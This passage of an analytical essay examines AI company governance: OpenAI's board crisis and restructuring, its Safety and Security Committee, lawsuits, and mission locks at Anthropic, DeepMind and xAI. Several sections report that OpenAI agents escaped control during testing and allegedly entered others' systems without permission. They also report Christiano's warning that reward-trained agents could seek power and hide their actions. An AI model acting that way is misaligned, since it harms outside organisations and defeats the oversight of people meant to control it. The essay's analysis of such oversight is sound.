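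Others may have kept quiet for financial reasons. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported on the terms, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped them. Employees' shares had helped unite the staff behind Altman the previous November, and the threat of losing them also discouraged former staff from warning the public.

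The departures add to the selection effect in any later comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic, because some of the cautious people moved there. They do not prove that OpenAI became less safe, since the company was growing very fast and competitors were recruiting its researchers.

### Why the board lost

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI's legal form guarded against the wrong people. The outcome fits that argument, since the board lost even though no shareholder voted or sued.

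The legal form still worked in part, because the directors were able to fire the head of one of the world's most valuable startups for reasons unrelated to its revenue. No court or investor overturned the decision, and the directors gave way in a negotiation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that such structures could still have merit, and suggest that regulators might appoint one or a few directors to an AI developer's board. Such a director would have been a powerful ally for OpenAI's board, but could not have supplied computers or replaced 700 employees.

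The board also handled the firing badly. It had no settled successor, so OpenAI had three chief executives in less than a week, and it lost the support of Sutskever, whose vote had made the firing possible. Toner has defended the board's decision to keep its plan secret, saying Altman would have done everything he could to stop it. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why the board said so little after the firing, when Altman already knew and the staff were left to guess the reasons.

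A better explanation from the board might not have been enough. Murati knew more than most employees about the complaints against Altman and shared some of them, but she still wanted him to stay. She testified that she had feared the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Employees who knew less and owned valuable shares would probably have been even harder to persuade. The board would probably have lost anyway because it depended on staff and Microsoft, but poor preparation seems to have made its defeat faster and more complete.

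One crisis cannot show how often mission locks fail. If locks fail in either 40% or 60% of such crises, and both rates seem equally likely beforehand, seeing one failure raises the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 60%. The crisis is stronger evidence against the idea that complete legal control guarantees control in practice, because the board had every formal power and still lost within a week.

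It is hard to tell from the crisis whether non-profit control made OpenAI's models safer. OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for most of 2019, a delay that began under the pure charity and continued under the capped-profit company. It also spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. There is little public evidence that the directors asked for either precaution, and an investor-owned company with the same managers might have taken both.

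## OpenAI's restructuring and its first year, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation outside the charity's control. The company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the charity would pay for projects in fields such as health care, education and science. Without a change of legal form, the money OpenAI had raised that autumn would turn into debt. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who opposed the plan, estimates from press reports that the charity would have held between 9% and 19% of the company. The charity would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

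### Why OpenAI kept the charity in control

An ordinary company could have made this change with the consent of its board and shareholders, but OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity was incorporated, and California, where it operated. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after the plan became public. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the plan.

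On 5 May 2025, OpenAI said that the charity would stay in control after all, but that the company would still remove the profit caps. Jennings' office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The campaigners had made similar demands in their open letters, and it is hard to separate the two influences, but the officials could back their demands with the powers of their office. OpenAI conceded no wrongdoing. Ten days after the announcement, it told Bonta that it had complied with its legal obligations and that many of the arguments in a petition against the restructuring "collapse under a fair account of the facts" (OpenAI, 2025).

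This is probably the clearest case of OpenAI's legal form as a charity changing what the company did. Neither official could have used charity law to demand the same of an investor-owned developer. But they changed OpenAI's structure, and that alone doesn't show whether its models are safer.

### The terms of the October 2025 deal

OpenAI and California agreed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced its own decision not to object the next day. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. These are the main terms:

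- The Foundation holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
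- The Committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend every meeting of the company's board. Within a year, at least one more director had to sit only on the Foundation's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
- The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

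The memorandum does not give the shareholdings. Claims Journal puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest.

The duty on safety questions is much stricter than a PBC's normal duty to balance several interests. If OpenAI's directors approved a dangerous release because a delay would cost shareholders $5 billion, they would breach the company's certificate of incorporation. But it is difficult to decide what counts as a safety question. Under the memorandum, everything the Committee decides counts, but directors could treat the budget for safety research, or the date of a launch, as ordinary business. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the duty for not clearly extending to lobbying, where profit and the mission may conflict.

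California is a party to the memorandum, so OpenAI cannot end it without the state's consent. This avoids a weakness of private contracts, which the parties can usually agree to rewrite. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute. But the Foundation only has to give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a new mission for the company. If he objected, he would have that long to study the change and go to court.

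The Foundation's control over the company's board is also limited because, according to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, it needs the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares, which is impossible without Microsoft's. Shareholders could therefore remove a director who delayed too many products, but the Foundation would choose the replacement. Removal will become easier if the company issues new shares and the Foundation's 26% stake shrinks.

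### Gains and losses against the 2019 structure

Not For Private Gain compares the deal with both the original plan and the structure OpenAI had used since 2019:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Deal of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control | Manages the whole business | None beyond its shares | Appoints the company's board and can veto actions on safety grounds |
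| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | On safety and security questions |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Attorneys general can oversee | The charity's management of the business | Almost none of the business | The charity's remaining powers and the terms of the deal |

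The campaigners call the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. The charity lost much of the legal power it had under the 2019 structure, when its board could overrule any business decision, from a partnership to the price of a product. However, the November 2023 crisis had already shown that the board could do little with that power without the support of staff and Microsoft, so the change may matter less in practice than it does legally.

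The charity's loss of control over AGI may matter more. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, so the charity could decide that nobody should sell it, but Microsoft's rights now include AGI.

The new rules are financially better for the charity in most cases, but worse if OpenAI becomes extremely successful, which is the case the old caps were meant for. In a hypothetical example, the old caps limit investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually pays out $500 billion, the charity gets about $10 billion under the old rules and $130 billion under the new ones, assuming it keeps its 26%. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the charity gets more than $4 trillion under the old rules and $1.3 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever its right to extra shares is worth.

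Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. OpenAI can now look for other suppliers, which should weaken Microsoft's informal control. But the purchase commitment gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep its revenue growing, whoever appoints the board.

Both states also wanted the company to keep OpenAI's Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. California's text requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will follow. OpenAI left the promise out of its 2026 principles. That does not by itself breach the duty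 to publish the Charter, but it suggests that OpenAI attaches little importance to the promise.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk asked a federal court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) named Altman, Brockman and many OpenAI companies as defendants, and its first claim was breach of contract. The outcome depended on two other claims, that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

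Musk had three years to bring his trust claim and two to bring his enrichment claim. He sued in 2024 and argued that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier because he had been close to its work in the early years. In May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree with OpenAI, The Free Press Journal reports. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed all of Musk's claims.

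The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he wins, that court would probably order another hearing rather than find that OpenAI broke the law.

The case suggests that donors are poorly placed to enforce a mission lock. OpenAI changed in steps over more than six years. A donor who sues over an early step can show little harm, but one who waits to see the outcome may miss the deadline to sue. Few donors can afford such a case, and those who can may have other motives. OpenAI's lawyer called this suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

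### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Committee is the part of the deal that bears most directly on the safety of OpenAI's models. Its authority comes from a resolution the charity's board passed on 15 September 2024, and from a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain complained that the resolution was still secret. The memorandum makes clear that the Committee can stop a release, but does not specify which decisions managers must bring to the Committee, or how early.

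Some dangers arise long before a model is released. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a veto over releases could not have prevented it. The Committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and could have demanded a better-isolated test environment if it knew enough about the existing one. Not For Private Gain (2026) called the incident the most significant test yet of the new governance arrangements.

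OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident. If its managers chose to pause, the pauses say little about the effect of legal form, because managers at an investor-owned company could have done the same. If the Committee imposed the pauses on reluctant managers, they would be the best evidence so far that the Foundation's control changes how OpenAI acts. The memorandum shows that the Committee had the authority to do so, but not that it used that authority. Paul Christiano, who joined the Committee in September 2026, does not discuss the pauses in his public statement about joining.

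The California Department of Justice did not require the Committee to publish its decisions. Not For Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to insist on written records, made at the time, of how the Committee reached each important decision. Such records would show who ordered the pauses.

The campaigners also doubted that part-time directors could oversee thousands of employees without staff of their own. But the memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. The Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree, so if the Committee lacks staff, the Foundation has probably not asked for enough.

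### Two boards with nine directors in common

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board by the autumn of 2026. If the Foundation's board dismissed the company's directors, it would therefore mostly be dismissing its own members.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This goes slightly too far, since the old board tried to do so when it fired Altman, but failed.

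Legally, the overlap is less of a problem for safety than for other matters, because both roles require directors to serve the mission on safety questions. Their duties diverge more when the company wants something from the Foundation, such as its consent to a sale. In practice, a director who spends most meetings on revenue and investors may find it hard to set those concerns aside when the agenda turns to safety. The memorandum addresses this with a yearly training session on directors' duties, led by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

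Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, became the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. His appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors. California's condition is more ambiguous. It requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the non-profit), besides the Committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. If it means someone in office at the deadline, he does count. Even the critics behind the report card accept the second reading.

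In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk that humans permanently lose control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these are rough personal estimates. He expects AI systems to take over AI research, perhaps within months or perhaps within several years, after which progress could speed up sharply. He also thinks that because developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, the agents could come to seek power and hide what they have done. He does not believe that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

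Christiano also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. By that standard, his appointment is weak evidence of a safer company until outsiders can see the Committee's work. It does show that requiring separate directors can bring in someone who is worried about the company's technology. An investor-owned company could also appoint such a person, but he would owe his duty to the company and its shareholders.

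### The Foundation's $167 billion and a stock-market listing

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which listed $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025. About $140.2 billion of this was shares in the company, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. Very little was cash. The Foundation started the year with about $14 million on hand and gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of its year-end assets.

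This wealth gives the overseers a financial reason not to halt a release. If a halt took 10% off the company's value, the Foundation's shares would lose about $14 billion. The non-distribution constraint stops directors from keeping that money, but they would have less to spend on disease research and their other programmes. Not For Private Gain raises particular concern about the right to extra shares, which takes effect only if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A company starting at $500 billion would have to reach $5 trillion. A long delay for safety could prevent the Foundation from receiving those shares.

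The old structure also gave the charity a stake in OpenAI's success, since it would receive any profits above the caps. But there was no deadline for earning those profits, so the charity could wait for them.

A stock market listing would probably add to the pressure. Claims Journal notes that the new structure opened the way for one, and by May 2026 the press expected it to be among the largest technology listings in history. In July, two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to scrutinize Altman's business interests in connection with a listing.

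Public shareholders would not choose OpenAI's directors as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares. They could still vote to remove directors, and anyone with $2 million of shares could sue over the company's public purpose. A daily share price would also show everyone, including employees who own shares, the cost of each safety delay. But a listed company has to tell investors about events that significantly affect its value, so a decision by the Committee to stop a major release might be harder to keep private.

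### Checking the critics' report card

The critics behind *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI on its first year under the deal. They conclude that it met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not the intent, and that it has dismantled its safety teams. Several of their claims are weaker than they look:

| Claim | What the sources support |
|---|---|
| Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline | He joined seven weeks before it |
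| The memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the Committee | It contains no such term, though the company must supply reasonable help |
| OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring | The wording in its tax form changed, but the memorandum preserved the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation |
| OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since then | OpenAI dissolved two of the four, superalignment and AGI readiness, in 2024 |

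The most important error is about the mission. A charity's certificate of incorporation defines its mission, while its tax form only describes it. OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission in its tax form, and the OpenAI Foundation leaves it out on its website, but the Delaware Department of Justice still describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. Claims Journal argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if their mission does not mention it. That might be true of an ordinary PBC, but the deal separately requires OpenAI's directors to put the mission first on safety questions.

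The critics are more persuasive about conflicts of interest. Citing documents from Musk's lawsuit, they report that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

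None of this proves that the terms were unfair. But the memorandum relies on a majority of independent directors, who must have no interest that could compromise their judgment, and it lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Not For Private Gain had warned about this in November 2025.

OpenAI has publicly answered some of the criticism. It still says its mission requires safety as well as capability. It has also published technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face incident, and says it has strengthened its safeguards. Its critics acknowledge that it asked California's governor for stricter rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the Committee, the rest of the board and the company's leaders take the risks. These replies concern OpenAI's efforts and intentions, and do not show whether the Foundation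 has ever overruled the company.

### California's suit against the Foundation and the company

When Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring, he said his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026, he sued both the Foundation and the company, blaming the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). If he is right, the concessions had not changed that culture after nine months.

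IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Public nuisance covers conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

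According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The larger number comes from OpenAI's own reports to investigators and is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders.

The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI works. It also wants the defendants to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and each pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would pay $400,000 in total. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the orders would probably matter more to a company valued at $852 billion.

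OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also described the company as constructive in its dealings with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state, by contrast, says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. According to early reports of the suit, no court had yet ruled on the claims.

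Neither claim depends on the memorandum or on a charity controlling OpenAI. California could bring both against an investor-owned developer, and Bonta writes in the complaint that AI companies must develop their models safely "like any business". The complaint's opening paragraphs mention neither the memorandum nor the Foundation's duty to its mission. The state could still use OpenAI's 2025 promises as evidence that the company misled the public, because the memorandum reserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

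Bonta may have had good reasons to rely on consumer and nuisance law. Courts defer to the judgment of a charity's directors, so it would be hard to prove that the Foundation's board had breached its duty. The memorandum also sets no standard for how OpenAI must isolate or monitor its tests. It entitles his office to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and timely information about the company's operations, but he still needed a subpoena in September 2026 to investigate the incidents.

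The Foundation is one of the defendants, and any money it pays would come out of assets it holds for the public. The state also appears to be using the words of a Foundation director, Christiano, against it. The complaint quotes a warning by "current and former employees" of a "meaningful risk" that humans will soon lose control of AI, and the wording matches Christiano's statement.

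## Mission locks at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Three of OpenAI's competitors have also sought or adopted mission locks. Anthropic's founders planned one in the company's first year, and the company still has it. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for one but never got it. Musk gave xAI a mild version in 2023 and removed it thirteen months later.

### How Anthropic's Trust works

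Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), but its founders thought this was too weak, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that customers and suppliers can bargain over their terms with the company, but the general public cannot. Anthropic therefore wanted most of its directors to answer to someone other than investors.

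Anthropic's investment documents from 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the founders and their lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design. The committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The Trust holds Class T stock, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original schedule for electing directors as one out of five, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached certain milestones. The Trust's share is now four of the board's seven seats.

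Mission locks tend to weaken as a developer grows and needs more capital, but Anthropic intended its schedule to give the Trust more formal power as the company's effects on society increased.

The Trust must also receive notice before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (October 2026), gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice does not let the trustees veto an action, so those who object have to work through the directors they elect. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.

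### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with Anthropic, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Two of the original five trustees were specialists in AI safety: Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND research institute, and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Both had left by spring 2024, Matheny because of a possible conflict of interest and Christiano for a government post. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical forum post, criticised Anthropic for not having replaced either of them by the end of May that year.

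Later trustees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is. Weiss saw the same problem in overseers who know less than the founders they supervise.

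### Who chose the present directors

This was the board on 7 October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed to list its shares:

| Director | Background | Who chose the director |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Holders of common stock |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president | Holders of common stock |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capitalist | Investors with preferred stock |
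| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Probably the Trust |
| Vacant | | The Trust |

Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the Trust, and loops inferred its role by elimination.

The seat became vacant when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not filled it five months later. That left three directors appointed by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive normally breaks a tie. The Trust had not yet filled a majority of the seats in March 2026 either, so its appointees can have outnumbered the other directors for at most three months before October. Anthropic gave the Trust the right to elect a majority on schedule, but Dario Amodei had the deciding vote through the summer because the trustees were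 slow to use that right.

### How shareholders can change the Trust

Anthropic calls the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to repair the design if it failed. Most changes need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But a supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power.

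*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concludes that Anthropic has never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders dislike. The criticism is fair to a point, since Anthropic had not published the percentages required for shareholders to override the trustees. The company's certificate of incorporation is public, but loops found no override rule in it, so the rule is probably in the trust agreement. In early October 2026, that agreement was still secret, as was a separate voting agreement that might oblige the trustees to choose directors in a particular way.

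Who counts as a voting shareholder also affects how strong the protection is. Anthropic said in 2024 that Amazon and Google, its largest corporate backers, held no voting shares and so would not count towards a supermajority. Excluding them stops them from voting the Trust away, but it also lets the other shareholders do so with fewer shares. If such backers owned 30 of every 100 shares and the rule required 75% of the votes, the other shareholders would need only 52.5 shares, barely half of the company, to change the Trust.

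### What the stock-market listing changed

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time, to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The listed company has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share |
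| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the other directors |

The seven founders cast the Class F vote together. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still in the arrangement has one vote on how to use it. If a simple majority decides, four founders can direct more than half of the general vote.

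The seven founders together own about 13% of the company, so their share of the votes far exceeds their share of the equity. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, and a safety delay that took 10% off the price would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That should reduce the temptation to put profit first, but a founder with ambitious plans for donations still has a reason to want a high share price.

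Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press report, says that the Trust freely chooses three directors and nominates a fourth, who can't join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Most coverage of the listing simply describes the Trust as choosing a majority of the board. The founders are likely to control the nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. Stock exchange rules would normally require the committee to be independent, but according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board.

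Suppose the trustees wanted the board to dismiss Dario Amodei for releasing an unsafe model. They could replace three directors at once, but they would need a fourth vote. The fourth director might agree with them, and the founders apparently could not remove that director on their own. But the trustees could not put someone more willing in that seat without the founders' help.

On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees join them, but outside investors cannot. The listing therefore strengthened the lock against investors but left it vulnerable to insiders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned particularly about employees who hold shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff sided with the chief executive.

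Anthropic may now face less financial pressure, at least for a while. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts its proceeds from the listing at about $79.4 billion. Together these are about three times the $69.8 billion it must pay for purchases and leases within a year, so an investor who threatened to withhold the next round of funding would not worry the board much. But the company has committed to spending far more in later years, which it can't do without rapid sales growth.

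The arrangement will change again when most of the founders have left and their special share disappears. Shareholders will then elect directors in three groups for three-year terms, which slows any hostile takeover. The Trust should have more real influence by then, but that may be too late if the most dangerous decisions arise while the founders are still in charge.

### The rewritten safety policy

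Anthropic made its best-known safety promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, rather than in its charter. Since 2023, the company had pledged to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had in place. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

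Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. The race model described earlier gives this argument some support, because one cautious team lowered the danger very little against four reckless rivals, though it helped a great deal against a single rival. Kaplan's argument is therefore much stronger if many developers are close to the frontier than if only one or two are.

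Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Time that he understood the change but worried that danger could now grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Under the old policy, managers would have had to make a decision when a model crossed a defined threshold, but now they can describe a rising risk in report after report and continue.

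Anthropic could change the policy without a shareholder vote or any change to the company's purpose. Earlier versions required the board to approve changes "in consultation with" the Trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to object, but they had no veto. Their advice is not public. Their appointees did not yet fill a majority of the board, so a Trust with its full powers might have blocked the change. Even so, the episode shows that a mission lock can leave a developer's most important safety promise unprotected.

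On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Mowshowitz, however, understands the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise if a competitor refuses to wait. Like the old pledge, the promise depends on the people who made it.

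### The dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic came under pressure from a government customer, the Pentagon, which wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February, two days after the new safety policy took effect, Amodei publicly refused to drop them. The government responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

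In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute Anthropic's stand partly to its legal form. They contrast Anthropic with OpenAI, which negotiated its own terms with the Pentagon. They argue that Anthropic exists to build AI safely, so its leaders cannot easily defend a contract that conflicts with this purpose, while OpenAI's leaders can defend such a contract as a source of income for the OpenAI Foundation, which spends its money on causes such as curing disease.

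This is a plausible account of how executives might justify their decisions, but a less convincing explanation of what they did. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety questions, which is a stricter formal duty than Anthropic's directors have. If the wording of directors' duties decided such disputes, OpenAI should have been at least as reluctant as Anthropic, unless its board treated the contract as ordinary business.

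Eldar and Ørberg also take the dispute as a sign that shareholders' power to override the Trust is reserved for extreme circumstances. But there is no public evidence that shareholders tried to use it, so the dispute reveals little about when they would.

Leadership seems the better explanation. Amodei spoke for the company throughout, and Anthropic's official statements on the dispute did not mention the Trust. An ordinary company could also have refused the contract. Legal form may still have helped indirectly, because investors could not easily have replaced Amodei, and employees who had joined for the mission might have left if he had given in. The pressure from employees would partly be a selection effect, since it depends on the kind of people Anthropic attracts.

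The timing makes a simple explanation based on legal form even less likely. In a single week, Anthropic gave up one commitment because of competition and defended another against the government, under the same leaders and the same legal structure. The difference probably came from how Amodei and his colleagues judged the two cases. They thought a pause by one company would achieve little, but Anthropic could keep its own models out of autonomous weapons whether or not its competitors did the same.

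### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in 2014. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, and Google agreed but never announced the board's members.

*DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article in The Economist's sister magazine 1843, described a more ambitious agreement behind the promise, under which the ethics board would control DeepMind's core technology if the company ever created artificial general intelligence. This would have been a strong mission lock, but it applied only to a technology that did not yet exist. The agreement was also secret, so outsiders could not tell whether Google was honouring it or what would count as artificial general intelligence.

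The founders kept asking for more independence. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) describes years of negotiations over a separate legal structure. The founders suggested, among other options, a structure that non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the staff in April 2021. A board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

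Google had obvious reasons to refuse DeepMind independence, which would have meant giving up control of an expensive asset while continuing to fund it. The founders had been in a much stronger position before the sale, when they could have walked away or sold to someone else, than afterwards, when their main threat was to resign.

Anthropic's founders avoided this problem by including a mission lock in the terms of their early funding, and later investors knew about it when they bought shares. DeepMind's founders accepted a promise and tried to turn it into legal rights after Google no longer needed their signature.

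DeepMind's founders remained worried about advanced AI, and Google is rich enough to delay a product, so Google's refusal does not mean that DeepMind neglected safety. But any caution at DeepMind has depended on Google's managers agreeing with it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which tied the founders' work more closely to Google's products.

### How xAI dropped its benefit status

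xAI started with a much weaker lock than Anthropic or DeepMind wanted. It registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation a month later. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", which is close to the standard wording in benefit corporation laws and mentions neither AI nor safety. xAI had no trust or charity to choose its directors.

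In May 2024, xAI amended its charter again and ended its benefit corporation status without announcing it. That also ended its duty under Nevada law to publish a yearly benefit report. Six months later, xAI joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. It still called itself a Nevada benefit corporation in court, and did so again as late as May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

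The change came to light in August 2025, after Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, published its findings and CNBC reported them. By then xAI had been an ordinary company for fifteen months. The amendment was on public file in Nevada but had gone largely unnoticed, even though formal rules are supposed to be hard to abandon quietly.

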